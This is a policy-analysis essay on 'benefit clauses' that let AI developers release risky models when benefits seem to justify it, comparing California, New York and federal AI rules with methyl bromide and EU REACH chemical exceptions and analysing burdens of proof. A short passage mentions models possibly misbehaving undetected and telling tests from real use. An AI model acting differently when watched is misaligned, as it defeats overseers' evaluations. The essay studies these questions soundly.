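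Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and far less for the leading developers. A fine of this size would rarely outweigh the profit from releasing a major model. The law probably deters companies more through publicity and through its protections for employees who report certain dangers and violations.

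Companies can also leave a benefit clause out of the legally enforceable document, as Anthropic does by keeping a separate compliance framework. Breaking Anthropic's scaling policy would therefore not automatically violate SB 53, but a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could violate it, whether the statement concerned the policy or the framework.

### The ban that New York removed

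New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from either weapons of mass destruction or serious crimes that the model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

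The ban would have applied regardless of what the developer's own policy allowed, so a company that followed its benefit clause exactly and published its reasoning could still have broken the law if a court found the risk unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to New York's RAISE Act that City & State New York (2025) describes as "a complete rewrite". She reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, and legislators introduced a second bill in January to make the agreed changes.

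Hochul signed those changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version no longer contains the ban. Like California, New York now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a framework with a benefit clause can satisfy both laws.

The two-step process has left at least one summary of the law out of date. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the December text as "prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks". That was accurate in December, but someone who relied on it now would wrongly think New York has a release standard.

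The maximum penalties also fell, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. New York kept a few rules stricter than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, where California generally allows 15 days. It also created a rule-making office in its Department of Financial Services. That office could ask developers for better information about how they accept risks, but it would probably struggle to restore by regulation a ban that the legislature had removed.

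### How benefits can make a risk "reasonable"

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had used the same standard a year earlier. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the bill a stricter version of SB 53.

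Neither bill mentioned benefits in its ban, but the word "unreasonable" can bring them in. In American negligence law, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act, or of the particular way in which somebody does it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines it this way. Judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Someone should take a precaution if

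B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. The burden can include benefits that the public loses because of the precaution.

The formula compares the burden of each precaution with the harm it avoids, so it is stricter than a comparison of total benefits with total risks. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay leads to 500 deaths but avoids 2,000, so the company should wait, however much good it does overall.

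Legislatures can tell courts and agencies whether to count benefits. Under the US pesticide statute, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. By contrast, since 2016 the Toxic Substances Control Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill contained no instruction either way, so a court would have had to decide whether to count benefits. The ordinary meaning in negligence law would have favoured counting them.

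SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care, judged partly by how their safety protocols compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This was weaker than a competitor clause because the comparison would have been relevant but not conclusive. But if the whole industry had been careless, a careless company would have looked more reasonable.

Even with benefits included, such a ban differs from Anthropic's clause in who makes the final decision. The company would have made the first judgement, but the attorney general could have challenged it in court, with access to internal documents. The attorney general would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which is difficult when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well. This burden of proof would have protected developers and weakened the ban where the evidence was poor.

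The best objection is that a developer could not have known in advance where the line was. A court looking back after a disaster might also have judged a sensible decision too harshly. Both problems are familiar in negligence law, which deals with them by building up precedents over many cases. AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for that.

### Waivers for the government's own AI

Federal agencies have been able to formally waive AI safeguards since March 2024, when the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum governed how agencies use AI and placed no duties on developers' releases. It required minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's safety or rights, such as realistic testing, a written impact assessment and continued monitoring. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by the deadline, unless it had a waiver or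 an extension.

The impact assessment already required the agency to state the benefits it expected and support them with measurements or other analysis. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless those benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. As in Microsoft's policy, showing a benefit was an additional requirement and did not excuse missing safeguards.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more safeguards for a specific system if applying them would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, if an agency wanted to use AI to find damaged houses in satellite images after a hurricane, consulting residents first might delay rescue. The officer could then waive the consultation but still require tests of the system's accuracy.

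The second ground is a kind of benefit clause, because it lets the value of an agency's work justify going without a safeguard. But the officer had to make the decision personally, based on a written assessment of that system in that setting. An agency could not get a waiver by arguing that its work as a whole does more good than harm.

M-24-10 also required the officer to report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence, and to reassess it if circumstances changed significantly. Agencies had to certify each year that their waivers were still valid and publish a summary of every waiver with its reasons, or state publicly that they had none. But the budget office did not have to approve waivers first, so the agency that wanted to use a system still decided whether the system qualified for a waiver.

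The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. It kept both grounds for a waiver and still required a written finding about the particular system. It changed the underlying requirements more, merging AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one "high-impact" category and dropping some safeguards, including specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination. It also exempted pilot projects that meet certain conditions, such as limits on size and duration.

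Neither memorandum requires the budget office to publish a total number of waivers, and a count of waivers alone would understate how often agencies go without the safeguards. An agency can decide that a system on the list of presumed high-impact uses does not actually meet the definition, and so needs no waiver. Under the 2024 rules, it could also ask for an extension of up to a year. Pilot projects need no waiver. An agency with no waivers may be very careful, or it may have used one of these other routes. To tell the difference, an auditor would need all the exemptions for each system in one place.

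Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so these waiver rules largely do not apply to the uses for which officials would most often claim an urgent need.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what a developer needs before it can release a model.

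| Proposal | Who tests the model | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

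Suppose the tests on a model are ambiguous, as Anthropic's biology tests were. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, the developer could not release the model until the regulator approved it, so delay and uncertainty would count against release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release it unless the government found enough evidence of danger to intervene. The SAFE AI Act would combine the two approaches. A developer would have to meet published standards, and the Secretary could still stop a model that met them but seemed unacceptably dangerous.

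The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want developers to carry more of the burden. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy, the Act's only Republican sponsor, says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Having government staff run the tests would reduce a developer's control over the evidence. Independent verification organisations could provide a similar check, but they may have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

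The FRONTIER Act sets no safety standards, but it could still affect benefit clauses directly. The first version, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to make rules on "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If that power survives, the Under Secretary could require a developer with a benefit clause to explain how it measures benefits and who makes the decision. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power.

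The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the July version would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revision instead sets a federal minimum, and the other two proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place. California may use that freedom. In November, it announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

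Hashim and colleagues describe the release rules in terms of danger and safety standards, with no provision that lets a developer offset a danger with benefits. An official deciding whether a model is unacceptably dangerous may well still think about the patients it could help or the companies that want to buy it. If Congress wants the decision based on risk alone, it can say so in a few words, as it did for toxic chemicals. If it wants officials to count benefits, it could require them to publish their estimate of the benefits and explain why a restricted release would not provide most of them.

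The emergency powers in these proposals, unlike the emergency exception in Anthropic's first policy, would tighten the rules by letting officials stop a model. Representative Jacobs describes the power in the SAFE AI Act as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The first FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

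Beyond regulating individual releases, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. A company could not avoid such a limit just by predicting that its next model would be very useful, unless the centre wrote an exception for that.

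Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and until then the Secretary's emergency orders would be the main protection.

### Approval before any statute requires it

The federal government already influences releases without any of these laws. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July 2026, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach.

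Informal approval takes the final decision away from the company, which answers one of the main objections to self-judging clauses. But government officials may also want a model released for reasons unrelated to safety, such as helping American companies stay ahead of China. If no statute sets a test, they can count that as a benefit without publishing a finding, and nobody can challenge their decision for applying the wrong standard.

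## Two older exceptions with a long record: methyl bromide and EU chemical permits

The benefit clauses in AI policies are a few years old, so nobody knows how well they would withstand ten annual reviews or a series of court cases. Environmental law has similar, older exceptions. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries from 2005 but let them apply to keep "critical uses". The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, lets companies keep using some of the most dangerous substances if the benefits outweigh the risks. Both regimes also require proof that no suitable alternative exists.

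The American exemption for methyl bromide was very large at first but shrank by 94% in eight years. Under REACH, companies used a carcinogen for years with a permit that a court later annulled, then kept using it without one.

### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers inject into the soil before planting to kill insects, weeds, fungi and worms. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*, 50 to 95% of it eventually enters the atmosphere, where it damages the ozone layer.

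The treaty's member countries agreed on the conditions for exceptions before the ban took effect. Under UNEP's *Decision IX/6* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), a use is critical only if the country that nominates it determines two things:

- going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption"
- users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops

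Even then, the country may produce or import more of the gas only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks cannot supply enough, and the country is making an appropriate effort to develop and approve alternatives. Rich countries must show that they have research programmes on alternatives.

American growers and food companies applied to EPA, and the US government decided which uses to nominate. An international technical panel reviewed the nominations, and the member countries approved an amount. A round took up to three years, and a new one started every year. EPA told applicants that they had to submit all their technical and economic evidence again, even if the government had nominated their use before.

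The panel reviewed alternatives, emissions, stocks and research, but each country judged for itself whether there would be a "significant" market disruption, and the text does not define "significant". This mattered less than it might have, because the country also had to satisfy the panel about alternatives, which researchers can test by treating one field with methyl bromide and another with steam and comparing the harvests.

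### How the American exemption shrank

EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the American amounts as percentages of a baseline from before the phase-out. Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, put the exemption at 9,500 tonnes for 2005 and 8,075 for 2006, which implies a baseline of about 25,500 tonnes. The table converts the percentages to tonnes using that baseline, so the requested and approved amounts are approximate. The last column shows how much pre-2005 methyl bromide the United States still had in storage.

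| Year | Requested, tonnes | Approved, tonnes | Stock at start of year, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,900 (39%) | 9,400 (37%) | 12,994 |
| 2006 | 8,900 (35%) | 8,200 (32%) | 9,974 |
| 2007 | 7,400 (29%) | 6,600 (26%) | 7,941 |
| 2008 | 5,900 (23%) | 5,400 (21%) | 6,458 |
| 2009 | 5,000 (19.5%) | 4,300 (16.7%) | 4,271 |
| 2010 | 3,400 (13.4%) | 3,200 (12.7%) | 3,064 |
| 2011 | 2,400 (9.4%) | 2,100 (8.1%) | 1,803 |
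| 2012 | 1,200 (4.6%) | 1,000 (4.0%) | 1,249 |
| 2013 | 640 (2.5%) | 560 (2.2%) | 627 |

In November 2004, the member countries approved a new US supply of 6,898 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2006, according to UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004). That was 59% of the total for all countries and more than twice the limit for the whole European Community.

A country could make more methyl bromide only if its stocks were insufficient. That condition is hard to reconcile with US stocks, which exceeded the country's entire exemption at the start of every year from 2005 to 2008. The United States may have had reasons not to use all of the stored gas. Some of it may have been of the wrong quality or promised to other buyers, and countries also had to consider what developing countries needed.

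But the country that wanted new production helped decide how much of its stock counted. UNEP's *Decision XVII/9*, which covers 2006 and 2007, required each country to fill the gap between its exemption and its permitted production from stocks that the country itself "has recognized to be available". The United States appears to have stretched the condition on stocks, although the other countries agreed to the result.

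In July 2005, the member countries responded to criticism by requiring each country to recommit to the criteria. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said this was aimed at the US government's leniency towards its methyl bromide users.

Annual renewal probably did more than the renewed promise. Each exemption lasted one year, so anyone who wanted another had to show again that no alternative would work. From 2005 to 2013, the amount the United States requested fell from 39% of the baseline to 2.5%. The member countries approved 86% to 95% of that amount each year, so their cuts explain little of the decline. The panel may have contributed indirectly, since a government has little reason to nominate a use that it expects experts to reject. Alternatives also improved, partly through the required research, and the figures don't show how much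 each cause contributed.

For 2015, the United States requested exemptions only for strawberries, fresh dates and dry-cured ham. By 2016, only California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork had an exemption. The table leaves out methyl bromide used under a separate exemption for quarantine and for treating goods shortly before export, so total American use was higher.

UNEP's *Decision IX/7* also lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency just by notifying the treaty's secretariat. The technical panel then helps evaluate the use against the normal criteria. Twenty tonnes is about 0.2% of the American exemption for 2005, so a country that abused the emergency rule could do little damage before the others found out. Anthropic's first policy also had an emergency exception, but with no limit on its size.

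### The benefit clause in REACH

REACH has a list of "substances of very high concern", such as chemicals that cause cancer or harm fertility. After a set date, companies may use a listed substance only with an authorisation. They can get one under Article 60(2) by showing that they adequately control the risk. If they can't, Article 60(4) still allows an authorisation when "socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to human health or the environment" and no suitable alternative exists.

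This is a true benefit clause, because it applies when a company has failed to show that the risk is under control. But even if the benefit is large, the European Commission has to refuse the permit if a safer substitute would work.

The applicant has to prove both points. Two committees of independent experts at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assess the risks and the economic case. The Commission then drafts a decision, and member state representatives vote on it. Authorisations normally carry conditions, and the Commission decides case by case when each one will be reviewed.

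Applications for EU chemical permits rarely fail. When the Court of Justice ruled on lead pigments in 2021, IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, wrote that the Commission had rejected "almost none" of nearly 200 applications. That is a campaigner's estimate, but the Commission has also said the expert committees gave a positive opinion in almost every case.

Companies with weak cases may not apply, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the Commission is lenient. Doyle (2024), in *ECHA update*, reported applications for only about 54% of the listed substances. The court cases are better evidence, because judges examined what the Commission knew when it granted the permits.

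### Lead chromate pigments

Lead chromates are bright, durable yellow and red pigments for products such as road markings, cranes and steel bridges. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction. In November 2013, the Dutch company DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two of them for six uses.

The Commission had good reason to doubt that these uses needed lead. One participant in the public consultation said alternatives were available in the EU for all of them, under certain conditions. Two member states and Norway said nobody in their countries used the pigments in yellow road markings, and one of the member states had banned that use 20 years earlier.

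In September 2016, the Commission granted the authorisation anyway. It limited the permit to cases where only these pigments could achieve the necessary performance, and gave companies using them until June 2017 to explain in detail why they needed them.

Sweden challenged the decision and won in the EU's General Court in March 2019 (case T-837/16). The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost on almost every point (*Commission v Sweden*, 2021, case C-389/19 P).

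The Commission lacked proof that substitutes would fail in each use. It argued that it had dealt with this by limiting the permit, but the judges held that the limit was no real restriction because it only repeated the test in the law. It would have left users to decide whether they needed the pigments, which was the question the Commission was supposed to answer. The Commission also could not issue the permit first and collect the evidence afterwards.

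The Commission also complained that the lower court had demanded certainty, which no scientific assessment can provide. The Court of Justice rejected that reading. It held that the Commission may accept negligible uncertainties after a detailed examination, but must refuse a permit if the applicant has not met its burden of proof. In 2016, the Commission had resolved much larger uncertainties in the applicant's favor.

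The Commission acknowledged that alternatives were on the market, but said they performed less well and that it had accepted no loss of performance. The Court of Justice called such a test unlawful because it would stop companies from replacing dangerous substances. Suppose lead paint lasts 20 years on a bridge and a safer paint lasts 19. Under the Commission's test, the safer paint would not count as an alternative, regardless of how many cancers it prevented.

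ECHA explained after the 2019 judgment that a company can still get an authorisation when alternatives exist in general but are not feasible for that company, as long as the benefits outweigh the risks and the company submits a plan for replacing the substance.

### Chromium trioxide

Chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use to plate and protect metal, causes cancer and genetic mutations. A group of companies applied to keep using it for six purposes, some of them very broad. One covered surface treatment in "various industry sectors", including cars, architecture and general engineering.

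The European Parliament objected in 2019. EEB (2020), a federation of environmental groups, warned the member states that the applicants lacked evidence about the risk to workers and the absence of alternatives. The Commission authorised the uses in December 2020. Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for most of those uses (case C-144/21). According to a summary in the Danish law reporter MRF (2023), the judges accepted that every scientific assessment involves uncertainty but agreed with Parliament on both objections.

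The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) sets out what applicants must now provide. Their measurements of workers' exposure must represent every site the application covers. They must describe each use precisely enough to compare it with alternatives, and justify the level of performance they say they need. A company that says its customers would reject a substitute must provide strong evidence, including of its efforts to persuade them.

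Broad applications made it easier to hide weak cases among strong ones. An application for "various" industries can cover both aircraft parts, which may need chromium trioxide, and bathroom taps, which may not. More recent permits are narrower. In February 2026, the European Commission (2026) authorised a Portuguese company to use the substance to chrome-plate plastic for cars, and on the same day it partly granted a Romanian company's application for coffee machines and bathroom products.

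*The Law Is Elastic but Does Not Bend* (Ribes Ortega, 2023) describes a failed challenge involving DEHP, a chemical that makes plastic flexible. The campaign group ClientEarth argued that the Commission should have considered evidence that DEHP disrupts hormones as well as harming reproduction. The Court of Justice disagreed because only the harm to reproduction was on the REACH list at the time. The Commission could therefore weigh the full benefits against only part of the harm. Anthropic's scaling policy has a similar gap because it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

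### Using the substance while the Commission decides

Companies that apply before the deadline can keep using a substance until the Commission decides. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to draft a decision after receiving the expert opinions, although the law allows three. During that time, companies do not have to follow the conditions that an authorisation would impose.

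An applicant can therefore benefit from a slow decision even if the application is eventually refused. The European Ombudsman wrote that some applicants may be exploiting this by submitting incomplete applications, but did not show that any particular company had done so. The first check covered only whether, in the Commission's words, "all the boxes have been ticked".

The Commission blamed the delays on the number of applications, disagreements among member states and the time it needed to apply the new case law. It also feared lawsuits if it refused applications that the expert committees had supported. It said it "no longer" uses conditions to repair applications that it should refuse for serious flaws, which suggests that it used to.

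The waiting rule also weakened the court victories. Annulling the lead chromate permit let DCC Maastricht keep selling the pigments, although the General Court had thought it would stop the sales. The company was again an applicant waiting for a decision, so the permit's limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for one pigment and 900 for the other no longer applied. The Court of Justice therefore kept the effects of the unlawful permit in place until the Commission made a new decision.

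In the chromium trioxide case, the judges kept the permit in effect for only one year, to give the Commission time to replace it. The Commission missed that deadline, so from April 2024 the companies could continue using the substance without the permit's conditions, and they still could in May 2025. They had never had to stop using it, even though the ban took effect in September 2017.

The Commission also checked other pending applications and found 12 that did not comply with the judgment. It asked those applicants for more information instead of refusing their applications. That is fair to companies that applied before the Court clarified the rules, but any that had met the original deadline could keep using their substances in the meantime.

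Methyl bromide users, by contrast, needed the member countries to approve a new exemption each year, so a late decision would have cut off new supply. Both regimes put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the exception, but under REACH a company could keep using a chemical for years without meeting that burden.

### No reform of the permit system

The Commission has abandoned the revision of REACH it promised in 2020. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft in September 2025, and Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced in April 2026 that no proposal would follow. The Commission instead plans to simplify the regulation's annexes, which it can do without Parliament. It no longer appears to be considering changes to the authorisation procedure, so applicants can still use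 a substance while their applications are pending. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that chemical industry groups supported the decision and civil-society groups opposed it.

The Commission is also trying to rely less on individual permits. Sagentia Regulatory's *European Commission signals intention to regulate chromium trioxide using restriction* (2024) reports that the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a general restriction on chromium trioxide and similar substances, the first time it had done this for a substance on the authorisation list. A restriction applies to everyone without individual applications, so the EU can decide once, when it writes the restriction, which uses are valuable enough to continue, instead of judging hundreds of separate claims about benefits.

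### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators could measure most of what they needed to know about these chemicals. EPA counted methyl bromide stocks to the tonne, and an inspector can measure how much chromium workers breathe in. Nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe in the same way, as the wide range of Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons showed. Refusing permission whenever serious doubt remains works well if a diligent applicant can remove the doubt, but for AI it might block almost every advanced model, including some safe ones.

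Substitutes for a chemical are also easier to test, because each permit application covers a particular use. A road authority can paint one road with lead pigment and another without. An AI developer can likewise test whether an older model, or a scan without direct access, finds as many software flaws as a new model. But a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and no test can show whether another company could replace Anthropic's influence on safety practices.

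Annual renewal suits a harm that builds up gradually. If the member countries approved 1,000 tonnes too much methyl bromide one year, they could limit the damage by approving less the next. But a single misuse of an AI model could cause most of the harm at once. The methyl bromide process, with rounds of up to three years, would also be too slow for AI, because a developer can move from a restricted release to a public one within weeks.

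Withdrawing permission works for an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can shut it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no regulator or court can recall every copy. A review after a year could stop the developer from releasing another model, but people could keep using the first one indefinitely.

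## Who has to prove what

Unlike the methyl bromide and REACH exceptions, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's benefit clauses do not specify who bears the burden of proof. Lawyers split this burden into a duty to bring evidence and a duty to persuade. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be.

### Evidence, persuasion and the standard of proof

A party with the duty to bring evidence must produce some before anyone has to consider its claim. A party with the duty to persuade loses if the decision-maker is still unsure at the end.

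A policy can require a developer to produce evidence about risk without requiring it to persuade anyone that a model is safe. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share its findings, even unwelcome ones. But its policy does not require it to hold a model back when the evidence is inconclusive.

It makes sense to ask for evidence from whoever has it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points. Outside critics usually have neither kind of information, so if a rule requires them to prove that a model is dangerous, most models will get through.

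A risk limit needs a standard of proof, which sets how sure the developer must be that the risk is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the developer's best estimate of a new model's risk is 0.08%, with a 30% chance that the true figure is above the limit. The model passes if the developer only has to show that the risk is probably below the limit, but fails if the developer has to be 95% sure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that whoever decides on a release should know how much confidence the safety argument deserves and what the main remaining doubts are.

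Companies mostly express their confidence in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive and undetected tendency to misbehave. It gives four arguments for this, but two support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

Weaker arguments can add up to a stronger conclusion if they are independent. If each one divides the odds that the conclusion is wrong by three, four of them turn even odds into 1 to 81, or about a 1% chance. But they may all depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the models cannot tell a test from real use. Together they might then be no stronger than one argument, which would leave a 25% chance that the conclusion is wrong. Anthropic lists the models' awareness of tests among the limitations of its analysis.

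### Who judges the proof

A burden of proof means little if whoever bears it also decides whether it has been met. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient. Williams and Freund similarly criticize Anthropic's Risk Reports, writing that the company will effectively be "grading its own homework" until more independent reviewers exist.

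In its *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), OpenAI promises to explain how it will "confirm internally and show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Outside evaluation should improve the evidence, but under the framework OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

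An outside judge also needs expertise, because a regulator that can't check developers' arguments can only trust them all or reject them all. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for demonstrating safety, but adds that governments must build the capacity to check their claims.

The table shows how the clauses described so far assign these roles.

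| Clause | Who must show what | To whom | How strongly | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's emergency exception, 2023 | Anthropic: an extreme emergency | Presumably its board, after consulting governments | Not stated | Ordinary limits apply |
| Anthropic's footnote on rivals, 2024 | Anthropic: a rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Its own leadership | Not stated | Safeguards stay |
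| Anthropic's benefit clause, 2026 | Anthropic: why it believes benefits justify the risks | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | OpenAI: a rival's weaker safeguards, and no meaningful increase in risk from lowering its own | Its own leadership | Must "rigorously confirm" the rival's conduct | Safeguards stay |
| Google DeepMind's open-weight clause | Google: benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks | Unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | Not stated |
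| Meta's release rule | Meta: safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Its own executives | Validated safeguards | No release |
| Microsoft's release rule | Staff: low or medium risk, and marginal benefits that outweigh it | Executive officers | Not stated | No release |
| EU Code of Practice | Company: acceptable risk | Itself, with its reasons sent to the AI Office | With a safety margin | No release |
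| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Applicant: exceptional public reasons | National authority | System must meet the Act's requirements | System waits |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general: company broke its own framework | Court | Presumably more likely than not | Company wins |
| New York's deleted ban | Attorney general: unreasonable risk | Court | Presumably more likely than not | Developer wins |
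| US agency waivers | Agency: safeguard would raise risk or block critical work | Its own chief AI officer | Written assessment of the system | Safeguard applies |
| Methyl bromide exemption | Country: market disruption and no feasible alternative | Expert panel and member countries | New evidence every year | No exemption |
| REACH authorisation | Applicant: benefits outweigh risk, and no suitable alternative | European Commission, advised by experts | Only negligible uncertainty allowed | No permit, but use may continue while an application is pending |

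Only Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's benefit clauses leave the last column open. OpenAI's competitor clause favours caution as written, but OpenAI itself decides whether any doubt remains.

### One model, two burdens

Suppose a developer claims that a new model will benefit society by 20 billion dollars. Experts put the chance that the model causes a catastrophe between 0.01% and 1%, and they value the harm at 10 trillion dollars. The expected harm is therefore between 1 billion and 100 billion dollars, and it equals the claimed benefit at a probability of 0.2%.

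The same estimates lead to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. If objectors must show that the harm exceeds the benefit, they have to prove that the chance is above 0.2%. They can't, because it may be as low as 0.01%, so the developer releases the model. If the developer must show that the benefit exceeds the harm across the whole range, it can't do so at the upper end and has to hold the model back.

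If the developer uses the middle of the range, the decision depends on how the middle is calculated. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 1% is about 0.5%, which gives an expected harm of about 50 billion dollars and rules out release. On a scale where each step multiplies the chance by ten, the middle is 0.1%, so expected harm is 10 billion dollars and the developer can go ahead.

The usual standard in civil lawsuits, "more likely than not", also works badly here, because it considers only which side is probably right and ignores how much harm follows if that side is wrong. Suppose the true chance is spread evenly over that tenfold scale. There is then a 65% probability that it is below 0.2%, so the developer can show that the benefit probably exceeds the harm. Yet the average expected harm over the range is about 21.5 billion dollars, which is more than the benefit, because the harm exceeds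 the benefit by much more in the bad cases than it falls short in the good ones.

The burden of proof also affects how hard the developer looks for evidence. A developer that has to persuade others has a reason to pay for research that might bring the top of the range below 0.2%. It loses that reason when objectors have to do the persuading, because it prevails by default and new research can only hurt its case.

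A developer can also use the same benefit to justify several risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' policies tend to judge risks one at a time and often do not say how to combine them. If a model carries four risks, each with an expected harm of $6 billion, a benefit of $20 billion outweighs each one but not their total of $24 billion.

### Why self-judged weighing favours release

Because a company keeps the profits but bears little of the harm, it can gain from a release that leaves society worse off. Suppose the developer in the example would earn 5 billion dollars from release and is worth 500 billion, all of which it would lose in a catastrophe. If it counts only its own money, it gains from release whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, which is five times the break-even point for society. This incentive is real, even though few executives would reason so coldly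 and a global catastrophe would hurt them too. It is one reason Koessler and colleagues think regulators are better placed than companies to set acceptable levels of risk.

Developers with optimistic estimates are also the ones that release their models. Imagine that five developers have similar models and honestly estimate the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The average is 0.4%, twice the break-even point of 0.2%, but the developer with the lowest estimate goes ahead, and the public gets a model that the other four would have held back.

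The same can happen inside one company if managers question alarming results more closely than reassuring ones. Anthropic, for example, followed up only the survey answers that implied more risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

Benefits also appear sooner than catastrophes. A company can count new users within days, but a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster will probably cause none. If every release carried that risk, a company would still have an 82% chance of making 20 releases without a disaster. At 0.01% per release, the chance would be 99.8%. Twenty releases without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of which of the two risks the company has been taking.

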